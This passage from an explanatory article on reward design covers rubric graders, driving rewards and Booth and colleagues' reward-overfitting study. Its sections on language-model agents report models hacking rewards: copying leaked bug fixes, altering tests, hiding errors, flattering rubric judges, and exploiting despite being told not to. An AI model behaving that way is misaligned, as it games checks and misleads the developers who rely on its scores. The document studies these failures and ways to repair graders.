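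The penalty can still be useful. In Jaeger and colleagues' example, CaRL tried to get out of the way but accelerated too slowly, so a better driver might have escaped. Wurman and colleagues also penalised GT Sophy for collisions it had not caused, after their attempts to assign blame had made it too aggressive. But such a penalty rewards avoiding places where others might hit the car, such as a busy intersection, even if waiting outside it would be poor driving. This problem can't be detected from the driving score, which penalises the car for the same collisions. A designer would have to watch the collisions and decide who was at fault.

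### Choosing the weights after training

GIGAFLOW (2025) keeps a reward with several terms but doesn't fix their weights before training. According to Jaeger and colleagues, whose own method competes with it, GIGAFLOW's designers vary the weights widely at random during training and give the policy the current weights as input, so that one network learns many ways of driving. After training, the designers search for the weights that make it drive best.

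A designer who finds the car too cautious can then change a weight without retraining. But this helps only with faults that a different weighting would correct. If a term measures the wrong thing, as Roach's obstacle rules did when they counted cars in neighbouring lanes, the designer still has to rewrite the term and retrain.

GIGAFLOW's policy scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive traffic, slightly more than the 93.1 of CaRL's best version. It learned from a trillion samples, 1,000 times as many as CaRL. Jaeger and colleagues think that learning so many ways of driving may have increased the number it needed. But GIGAFLOW counts a sample for every vehicle in the scene, and its simulator is so fast that the two methods needed similar amounts of computing power. The scores provide little evidence about the simple reward, because the version of CaRL that scored 93.1 was trained on the weighted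 sum.

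## Revising the graders of language-model agents

In a language-model agent, the policy is the language model, which plans in writing and issues commands, for example to edit a file or run a program. A grader usually scores the result once, at the end of an attempt, whereas a driving reward measures speed, position or distance at every step.

For coding tasks, the grader is usually a set of unit tests, which run the agent's program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. For tasks without a checkable answer, it may be a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Designers can also write a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model, the judge, checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus pitfalls to avoid. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$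 is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise.

How a designer can revise a grader depends on the grader's form. Designers usually revise a reward model by collecting human judgements of the policy's latest answers and retraining on them, which *CARE* (2026) describes as costly and slow. They can revise a rubric by editing its text.

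Many of these studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and GRPO makes an attempt more probable if it scored above the group's average. In the common version, the size of the adjustment depends on the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If $k$ of $G$ attempts pass with a score of 1 and the rest get 0, each passing attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. With 16 attempts, that is 1 if eight pass and about 3.9 if only one does.

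GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet solve, where the exploit may be the only attempt that passes. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is why exploits overtake honest attempts earliest on hard tasks. If every attempt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

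A language-model agent earns 1 for a pass whether it solved the problem or cheated, so a designer can't distinguish the two by comparing the returns of successful attempts. Exploiting has a higher expected return only because it succeeds more often. To detect exploits, the designer needs a stricter grader that isn't used in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models for 500 steps on a test program with known leaks and kept a strict version for measurement. The gap between the two pass rates shows how often the agents exploited the leaks.

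### A rubric revised between training stages

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) revised a rubric partway through training. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model, on tasks such as creative writing and emotional support. They had more than 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both together. Training began with following precise instructions and later moved on to open-ended tasks.

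In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and its reward rose without its answers really improving. Huang and colleagues examined answers with unusually high rewards and sorted the exploits into recurring patterns. Their published remedy targets two of these patterns, opening praise for the user's question and praise for the answer itself, for example in a closing note that called the response well structured and comprehensive.

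The researchers then wrote a defence rubric and used it in all later stages. It directs a language model to check whether an answer's first sentence praises the question, then to search the whole text for three forms of self-praise. Either fault incurs a multiplicative penalty with a factor of 0, so the answer scores zero regardless of its merits.

Huang and colleagues report that the defence rubric reduced the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, so training became more stable and they could continue it for longer. They don't report how often either exploit occurred before or after the revision. The later stages also used different tasks and rubrics, which may have contributed to the stability.

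The finished model averaged 70.50 on seven benchmarks, against 65.29 for the original model, but this gain comes from the method as a whole. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 83.55 to 81.70. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) separately tested the released model and also found gains on several open-ended benchmarks and a drop on IFEval.

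The defence rubric checks only the first sentence for praise of the question, so a policy could still exploit it by moving the compliment to the second. The rubric also wrongly gives zero to some good answers. If a user asks whether a research question is a good one, an answer that begins by saying it is gets zero, because the model applying the rubric is given only the answer and not the user's message.

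### Judge errors and missing criteria

A poor answer can get a high rubric score because the judge misapplied a criterion or because the rubric has no criterion that covers the answer's flaw. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these causes by having stronger judges grade the same answers. A stronger judge can correct a misapplied criterion, but it will still score the answer too high if it follows a rubric that omits the flaw.

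*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a judge that could give high scores to answers that claimed to meet the rubric but lacked the derivation or explanation it asked for. Answers increasingly made such claims as training went on. After 600 steps, all eight answers to a question received full marks on 41.2% of questions, so the rubric could no longer distinguish among them. The researchers regraded suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion and was told not to credit bare claims.

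A designer can also give the judge less to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks criteria with ordinary code where possible and otherwise shows the judge only the context it needs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues gave judges known biases so that they could see when a policy began to exploit each one. This is difficult in ordinary training because several biases act at once.

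Criteria missing from a rubric can do as much damage. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate.

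Criteria that an answer could satisfy by including something, such as a particular medical fact, carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. The share of these criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which is worth roughly 13 points out of 100. The other criteria together carried less than 10 points, so the policy could have failed all of them and still raised its score by adding material. A more accurate judge would not have changed this, but a heavier penalty for errors and padding might have.

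*CARE* proposes rewriting a criterion if it has a loophole and adding one if the rubric does not cover a new exploit. *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model review attempts during training and recommend either patching an exploit or raising the standard. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor answers to a fixed list but can't add a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins.

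A rubric may itself be a revision of a simpler grader. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers to mathematical problems through unsound reasoning, including sudden jumps to the result. A grader that checks only the final answer gives these solutions full marks, so the researchers proposed rewarding the reasoning with a rubric. This closes the loophole but lets the judge's mistakes affect the reward.

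### Leaked answers in coding tasks

In many coding tasks, an agent must fix a bug in an old version of a public program. The developers have already fixed the bug, so the agent may be able to find and copy the published fix. The copied code is correct and passes any fair test. To remove this exploit, a designer has to restrict what the agent can access or examine how it obtained the answer.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on two language models, gives several examples of exploits. An agent asked to fix pytest, a program for running tests, installed a newer release and read the corrected source. In another task, it looked up the original fix in the change history of Django, a web framework.

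Xiaomi removed later versions from each project's history, deleted build files and caches that might reveal the answer, and restricted network access. It also told agents not to look up existing solutions. A separate agent then searched the cleaned environments for exploits and found many that had not appeared in training. Each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses, so Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent could no longer find an exploit in any environment.

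During training, Xiaomi continued to audit attempts and set the reward to zero whenever its grader confirmed that an agent had used a leaked answer. Xiaomi reported that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run. This figure excludes exploits that the grader missed, and it covers only training after the clean-up, so it does not show how much the clean-up reduced exploits.

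Cursor, a company that makes coding software, measured the effect of closing similar leaks in an evaluation rather than in training. It reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at its maximum setting, had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks. After Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

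Opus's score fell much less than its rate of copying would suggest. If 63% of its successes had depended entirely on the leaks, its score would have fallen by about 55 points, but it fell by only 14. Opus could probably solve most of those tasks without the published fix, so an agent may exploit a leak because it is easier, even when it can solve the task without it.

Tests can still be incomplete after the environment is cleaned, so Xiaomi also had an agent attempt each task four times and a second agent judge every solution against the task description. The tests seemed to miss something when they passed a solution that the second agent judged wrong, and seemed too strict when they failed one it judged right.

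Even correct tests can reward poor work. According to Xiaomi's own audits, policies trained on tests alone increasingly hid errors, loosened checks and changed settings to suit the evaluation. Xiaomi then had a grader compare the passing attempts at a task and gave more credit to the better ones. Policies trained this way tended to make smaller, more precise changes.

For some other coding tasks, Xiaomi scored each attempt separately and multiplied the test result by scores for the solution and for the agent's conduct:

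$$R = R_{\text{test}} \cdot S_{\text{solution}} \cdot S_{\text{behaviour}}$$

A failed attempt still gets zero, but a working solution can also lose most of its reward if the grader misjudges either quality.

### Changing the training instructions

The designer can also leave the loophole open and tell the model during training that exploiting it is allowed. This method, called inoculation prompting, aims to change what the model learns from being rewarded for an exploit. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the instruction gives the model a reason for the behaviour, and that this reason is absent in ordinary use. The model should then associate the exploit with the instruction rather than with coding tasks in general.

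This matters because models may carry exploitation over from training to other tasks. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that deceptive habits learned from exploits can transfer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the leading models it tested exploited some tasks, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased how often models did so.

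*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives two versions of the instruction. Both warn the model that some training environments may have loopholes and describe examples, such as ending a program before the tests can report an error. One version permits such exploits, while the other asks for them outright and explains that they will help the developers find weaknesses in the environments.

In *Countdown-Code*, two models trained with an instruction that pointed to the loophole exploited it in nearly 100% of attempts. When the researchers removed the instruction for testing, the exploit almost disappeared. Changing the instruction worked as intended but did not repair the training reward. An agent that exploits the test on nearly every attempt gets little practice at the actual task. It might also return to the exploit if a user's request resembles the training instruction.

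Forbidding exploits, the more obvious approach, does not always work. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the company's results on tasks with no honest solution.

| Model and task | Exploit rate without a warning | Exploit rate when told not to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
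| Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The warning reduced exploits in three of the four cases, but the exploit rate rose for Opus 4.6 in computer use. The warning was given to finished models, so these results don't show what would happen if it appeared throughout training. MIRI's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while mentioning them in their written reasoning.

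### Penalties, filters and repairs

Lu and colleagues at Tencent compared several responses to exploits in one set of coding environments. They planted loopholes in 256 software projects and trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model. A detector checked the behavior of the agent's code for signs of cheating, such as altering the tests or reading files that contained the answers.

Penalising detected cheating can teach a model to hide it. Lu and colleagues' own method therefore leaves the score of a flagged attempt unchanged and repairs the environment for later attempts. A language model proposes a patch, which may move the answers out of reach, lock the test files or add new tests. The patch goes into use only if it passes three checks:

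1. The task and its existing tests must remain intact.
2. The exploit that triggered the repair must now fail.
3. A known correct solution, and earlier solutions that the detector did not flag, must still pass.

These checks also guard against false alarms. If the detector flags a valid solution, a patch would have to make that solution fail while other correct solutions still passed. If all correct solutions behave alike under the tests, no such patch exists and the environment stays unchanged. But an overly strict new test could break this assumption by rejecting an unusual correct solution along with the exploit.

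The table compares responses that all relied on the same detector. The new tasks still contained loopholes, and the last column shows the share of these tasks that the model genuinely solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Response | Exploits during training | Exploits on new tasks | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Give flagged attempts zero | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
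| Remove tasks with flagged attempts | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Learn nothing from flagged attempts | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.30% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| Repair it and similar environments | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

Before this training, the model solved 24.2% of the new tasks. Training on the flawed tests therefore made it much better at passing them without improving its programming. Removing the affected tasks did not help, because only 5 of the 256 tasks were left by step 55.

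Scoring flagged attempts as zero suppressed exploits almost completely, but the model solved fewer new tasks than it did with repairs. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the detector mistakenly flagging valid solutions, which then also scored zero. Ignoring flagged attempts avoids penalising them but can leave the model with nothing to learn from on a hard task.

The evidence that repairs beat penalties is weaker than the evidence that either beats doing nothing. The model solved 56 of 120 new tasks with the most extensive repairs and 46 when exploits were penalized with zero scores. The published uncertainty ranges cover variation between tasks but not between training runs, and each approach appears to have had only one run. The model had also been trained on 3,000 examples of cheating beforehand, so exploits may have emerged sooner than they otherwise would.

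All these responses depend on noticing the exploit, and the detector's checks closely match the loopholes the researchers planted. The researchers also studied projects whose only fault was too few tests, where an agent can pass with a wrong program and leave no sign of tampering. For these, they generated five extra inputs from each task description and compared the outputs of programs that had passed. If the outputs differed, at least one program was probably wrong, and the repair model used the disagreement to write a new test. Lu and colleagues report that this cut such exploits to about a tenth, while isolating the tests from the agent repaired none of these projects.

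## What trial and error does to a reward

Most designers revise rewards by hand and publish only the last version. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had recently designed a reward, and 22 of them had refined it by trial and error. All eight driving teams in the other survey, by Knox and colleagues, had done the same.

Seven survey respondents had closed a loophole after seeing a policy exploit it, and 13 had changed the reward because performance had levelled off too low. Comparing the returns of example behaviours can show whether a problem comes from an exploit or a local optimum, but only two of the 24 had scored such examples, while 18 had watched the finished policy.

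Published papers are a poor record of such revisions. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers on driving, and nine of them left out part of even the final reward or training set-up. Booth and colleagues instead studied revision on a task small enough for them to test thousands of rewards.

### Reward overfitting

The task, Hungry Thirsty, is a version of Singh and colleagues' task in which a simulated animal can't eat while thirsty and is judged by the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Here food and water are in two randomly chosen corners of a small grid with internal walls, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The animal is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

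A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each state, in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, and neither. The metric corresponds to the reward [0, 0, 1, 1].

Let $F_D(R)$ be the average metric score of policies trained on reward $R$ across a set $D$ of training set-ups. Booth and colleagues call a reward $R_1$ overfitted to a narrower set $D_1$ if there is another reward $R_2$ such that

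$$F_{D_1}(R_1) > F_{D_1}(R_2) \quad \text{and} \quad F_D(R_1) < F_D(R_2)$$

In words, $R_1$ gives better results than $R_2$ in the set-ups where the designer tried it, but worse results across the wider range. One such $R_2$ is enough to meet the definition, so the definition is a weak measure of how serious the problem is. A better measure is how often two rewards swap rank when the set-up changes.

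Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, with ten agents for each combination of reward and settings. They ranked the rewards by the total metric score over training. They also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Training each agent with these algorithms takes minutes, so this comparison covered only 107 rewards.

The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between pairs of rankings. It is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order, and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree.

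| Set-ups compared | Rewards | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor of 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor of 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
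| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that two rankings agree on about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A sample of 107 rewards is too small to distinguish a weak correlation from none in the comparisons between algorithms, and only the comparison between PPO and A2C was statistically significant.

The effect was very large for some rewards. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents went without hunger for about 47 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 6 at 0.99. Booth and colleagues confirmed this difference with 1,000 further training runs at each setting.

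Some of the disagreement between rankings has causes other than overfitting to the learner. A different discount factor can change which behaviour earns the most, as it did for the idling car. Changing the learning rate can't have this effect, so the correlation of 0.11 between learning rates is clearer evidence that a reward's rank depends on how the agent learns. Ranking by the total over training also penalises a reward from which the agent learns slowly but eventually reaches a good policy.

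Some of the disagreement is probably also noise. None of the comparisons is between two rankings from the same set-up, so they don't show how well rankings agree when nothing has changed. Repeated runs suggest that chance affected the scores. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C in the first ten runs. In 30 further runs it averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C, so the gap remained but shrank by almost half.

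Booth and colleagues also retested the best rewards, comparing the top reward for one set-up, in that set-up, with the top three from another. The set-up's own top reward did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involved [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the top reward at a discount factor of 0.99. When retested at discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, it did better than the rewards that had come first there, slightly at 0.5 and clearly at 0.8. Some rewards therefore carry over to other settings. A designer who tries many rewards and keeps the one with the best score from a few runs may be choosing the luckiest.

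### Thirty experts on a small grid

Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people designing a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Most were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. All had used or researched reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth. They had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and during that time they could train agents and watch them. The first 12 worked on a grid of 36 squares. They struggled, so the other 18 got one of 16.

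Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Every available algorithm could have learned from the metric itself, but 97% of participants added shaping anyway. Half said they made at least one change because they had noticed an error. Others chose some numbers more or less arbitrarily.

To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward that a participant had tried, using PPO, A2C and DDQN with standard settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with any of the three algorithms, one of the participant's other rewards beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes. Fifteen of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts met this criterion. One participant tried a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN, but submitted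 one that gave 0.2.

The 68% figure probably overestimates overfitting in the strict sense. The threshold is only four steps in a 200-step episode, and each participant's rewards had several chances to cross it. The test also leaves out the algorithm and settings the participant chose, so it doesn't check whether the submitted reward was better than the others in that set-up, as the definition requires.

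The evidence that many rewards failed to encode the task is stronger. For each submitted reward and discount factor, Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy with value iteration, which calculates the value of every state from the rules of the environment. They then computed a second policy the same way from the metric and compared the two policies' metric scores. Because no agent had to learn anything, a lower score for the first policy meant that the reward favoured the wrong behaviour.

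Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed this test when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that failed in some layouts. Each new agent got a random layout, and a third of the layouts had food and water in opposite corners. A participant who trained a single agent on a reward therefore had a two-in-three chance of seeing it only in an easier layout.

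### Judging states one at a time

Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking the four states from worst to best. One gave −1 to being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 to being only thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, and 1 to being neither. Each number is a plausible judgement of a single moment, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

In the hardest layout of the 16-square grid, food and water are nine steps apart. An agent that walks to the food without becoming thirsty gets 0.3 on each of the nine steps, or 2.7. It can then eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns about 10. It loses 9 on the nine steps back to the water because it is hungry and thirsty. The round trip takes about 28 steps and earns about 3.7.

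An agent that stays at the water gets 0.3 for every step when it isn't thirsty, or up to 8.4 over the same 28 steps. Even if it were thirsty on one step in ten, it would get about 4.8. Most trips go worse than the one above, because the agent has only a 39% chance of covering nine steps without becoming thirsty. Staying at the water therefore earns more reward, but the agent never eats and its metric score is zero.

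Replacing the 0.3 with 0, so that the agent gets nothing for standing at the water, would not be enough to make it leave. A successful trip would then earn about 1, but an agent that became thirsty on the way would lose 1 on each step back. Since about six in ten trips end like that, the average trip would lose reward, and staying at the water would still be better. The penalty for being hungry and thirsty, which looks like an incentive to eat and drink, would keep the agent from setting out.

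Another participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which includes one. This reward function works when food and water are three steps apart, because a successful round trip of 16 steps earns about 11.4 and staying put earns at most 8. When they are nine steps apart, a successful trip and staying put both earn about 14, so the risk of an unsuccessful trip makes staying put better. Someone who watched the agent only in the easier layout would see it go back and forth between food and water as intended.

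Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. Booth and colleagues consider this neglect the main cause of the invalid rewards. They note that non-experts made the same mistake in an earlier study when teaching agents through feedback.

### What observed behaviour can establish

These results support a general argument that a designer can't certify a reward by revising it until the trained policy behaves well.

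1. A reward is free of exploits only if no behaviour that the policy could learn earns more than the intended behaviour while doing worse at the task.
2. By watching a trained policy, a designer learns about the behaviour that training found in one set-up.
3. If training did not find a certain exploit, the policy behaves just as it would if the exploit did not exist.
4. Training in a different set-up may find that exploit.

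Good behaviour is therefore evidence about the combination of a reward and a set-up, and can't show that the reward would be safe in a different set-up.

The claim most open to dispute is that a different set-up may lead to new exploits, so testing in one may not be enough. Pan and colleagues found direct evidence for it when their larger networks stopped cars on the ramp where smaller ones had merged. The correlations from Hungry Thirsty are less direct evidence, since a reward can fall in the rankings just because it is harder to learn from.

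*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a new agent is trained on a reward that worked for an earlier one. The rewards were neural networks trained on simulated human judgements of which of two pieces of behaviour was better. The judged behaviour came from the first agent, so the agent and the reward developed together. The researchers then froze the reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

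In one experiment by McKinney and colleagues, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. With a single learned reward, some new agents did much worse than the first agent, and a few scored close to zero. With the average of five learned rewards, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The first agent performed about the same in both cases, so testing the rewards on that agent alone would not have revealed the difference. The researchers traced the failures to states that the first agent rarely visited, where the learned reward was sometimes much too high.

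In another experiment, with a simulated running robot, giving the first agent more training between rounds of judgements made it run better but made new agents run worse. These tasks were simple, and nobody had revised the rewards by hand. But the same problem could arise with a hand-written reward if its designer corrects it only for situations the current policy reaches.

Repeated revision also makes good behaviour weaker evidence that the reward is sound. A designer who keeps revising until the policy looks right will stop as soon as training in the current set-up no longer produces an exploit, whether or not any remain. The same behaviour would be stronger evidence if the designer had chosen the reward in advance.

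Watching a policy can show that its reward is bad, but Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour of published driving policies. They suspect that trial and error had already removed such loopholes. Most of the rewards still failed several of the simple sanity checks that the researchers applied without training anything.

### When a reward has to work only once

A designer might reply that a reward is only a means of producing a policy, so if the policy drives well, it doesn't matter how the reward would work with another algorithm. McKinney and colleagues accept a version of this reply, in which somebody who needs only a policy that works passably in the exact training environment can keep the policy and throw away the reward.

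The reply holds if the designer deploys the policy that passed the tests and doesn't train it further. The tests must also cover the situations the policy will encounter, and the metric must measure what matters. For example, an agent trained on the last Hungry Thirsty reward above would be perfectly good if food and water were always three steps apart.

Designers often break these conditions by training again. Knox and colleagues suspect that most designers train the final policy for longer than the policies they used to choose the reward, which would make the final run a new set-up. Rewards also pass from one team to another. In Booth and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 24 respondents had started from a reward that somebody else had written. When Jaeger and colleagues trained on Roach's reward with a larger mini-batch, the driving score fell from 34 to 2.

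The reply also fails when researchers use a reward to compare algorithms, because the algorithm they used while revising the reward has an advantage. In an example from Booth and colleagues, researchers remove one component of an algorithm and performance falls. The component may be useful, or the researchers may have tuned the reward to an algorithm that included it.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward, one that states the task and stays fixed, and one that helps the agent learn and is tuned like any other setting of the algorithm. Knox and colleagues also accept trial and error for a shaping reward that the designer keeps separate from the true one. They accept it too when a designer watches a policy and reconsiders what the metric should be, provided the designer changes the reward only to match that new view. Either approach requires the designer to write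 down what counts as success, which is easy in Hungry Thirsty and much harder for a car in traffic.

### Limits and later studies

Hungry Thirsty is one small task with four adjustable numbers and an exact metric, and the people designing rewards for it had one hour. A driving reward has many more terms that can interact, which might make mistakes more common, but driving researchers have months to find them. The figures of 68% and 53% therefore don't predict how often professional designers fail.

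Two later studies also found that practitioners struggle to predict what a reward will do. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, mostly based on those from the earlier study, and asked them to choose the reward in each pair that better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 recorded episodes. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on that reward scored higher on the metric. When participants saw only the rewards and the ranked episodes, they chose correctly 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw a score for how closely each reward reproduced the expert's ranking, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The score had an advantage because the researchers had generated the expert's ranking from that same metric.

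In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the returns their weights gave to 15 pairs of recorded landings, and which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw a score for how well their returns agreed with the expert's preferences. Policies trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the five participants without the score. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 points. With only five participants, this means that one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did.

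The participants without the score had adjusted their weights 50 times on average and still made mistakes. But they had revised against recorded landings and never saw a policy trained on their reward. Neither study therefore repeats the tests for overfitting or shows how often practitioners would have caught their mistakes by watching a trained agent.

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about people without AI expertise. In simple tasks, participants were about as good at writing a reward that would produce a given behaviour as at stating a goal that would, although they strongly preferred goals. The tasks had no randomness, so participants did not have to weigh risks such as becoming thirsty on the way to food. The study also used a lenient definition of a correct reward, which required only that the intended behaviour be among those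 that earn the most. A reward of zero for everything would meet this definition, because every behaviour would earn the same.

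## Revising rewards with language models and human comparisons

Software can do much of the work of revising a reward. A language model can write the reward as program code and rewrite it after seeing how the trained policies did. Alternatively, an algorithm can keep the designer's reward and use other evidence, such as people's comparisons of recorded behaviour, to infer where that reward differs from what the designer meant.

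### One round of Eureka

Eureka, a method Ma and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model instead of a human to design the reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one actual round of revision on a task where a simulated robot arm must press a button.

1. The language model read a description of the task and wrote eight reward functions in Python. It did not see the reward that comes with the simulator, known as the reference reward.
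2. A program checked the code, and all eight functions passed.
3. PPO trained one policy on each reward for a million steps.
4. Eureka measured how often each policy pressed the button. The policy trained on reward A succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the worst policy in none.
5. Eureka kept reward A and discarded the other seven. The language model then received a summary of how A's terms, such as those for reaching the button and pressing it, had changed during training, and wrote a revised version.

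The summary of the terms helps diagnose problems with the reward. If a term stays near zero throughout training, the policy probably never reached the part of the task that the term rewards. A term that reaches its maximum early gives the policy no further guidance.

Eureka doesn't compare the returns of observed and intended behaviour, so when a reward produces no successes, it doesn't distinguish a loophole from a reward that was merely hard to learn from, and discards the reward either way. Each reward gets only one training run, so the selected reward may have scored highest partly by luck. Booth and colleagues' repeated runs also suggested this problem.

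### Choosing between candidate rewards

Eureka needs a program that measures success. It's easy to write one that checks whether an arm has pressed a button, but nobody has a formula for good driving. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) therefore used human judges. The researchers had GPT-4 write rewards for a driving simulator and trained a policy on each. Evaluators watched pairs of 30- to 40-second videos and chose the better driving or declared a tie. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and give more points for beating a highly rated opponent.

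The evaluators also ticked boxes for what they liked about the driving and what they wanted improved, and GPT-4 received this feedback when it revised a reward. Each revision either changed one term of a reward or combined terms from two rewards. Hazra and colleagues thought Eureka risked settling too early by keeping only one winner per round. REvolve instead divides its rewards into several groups and keeps a new reward if its rating is at least its group's average.

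Evaluators see only the driving, so a fault in the reward code can go unnoticed until a policy has trained on it. In one of Hazra and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 revised a reward by replacing one measure of smooth driving with another. As printed, the reward adds terms for speed, smoothness and distance from obstacles, subtracts 1 for a collision, and clips the total to between −1 and 1. When no obstacle is within 20 metres, the distance term alone is worth 1. A car on a clear road therefore gets the maximum reward whether it drives smoothly, swerves or stands still, and GPT-4's revision does not change this. The printed example may leave out terms, but a designer could find this loophole by adding up the terms before training a policy.

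RDA (Reward Design Agent) evaluates policies with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The model divides an instruction into subtasks and scores each policy on every subtask, using frames from the policy's recorded behaviour. RDA keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score, then revises both the reward and the list of subtasks. This is meant to avoid policies that reach the goal while ignoring the rest of the instruction, which can happen when the only feedback is a success rate.

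A 2025 method for Gran Turismo, the game in which GT Sophy raced, also works without a program that measures success. A language model proposes reward terms, and the method trains policies only on the candidates that agree best with earlier judgements. A vision-language model describes pairs of clips, and a language model uses the descriptions to pick the better driver. The method ranks the drivers from these choices, and a person comments on the winner before the next round.

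### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

The original tests of these methods differed in their language models, learning algorithms and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that rebuilds 14 methods from shared parts so that researchers can compare them directly or change one part at a time. The paper compares six of the methods (Eureka, REvolve, RDA, CARD, R\* and RF-Agent) on 21 tasks from four collections, which cover robot arms, simple simulated bodies, robots that assist patients, and humanoid robots.

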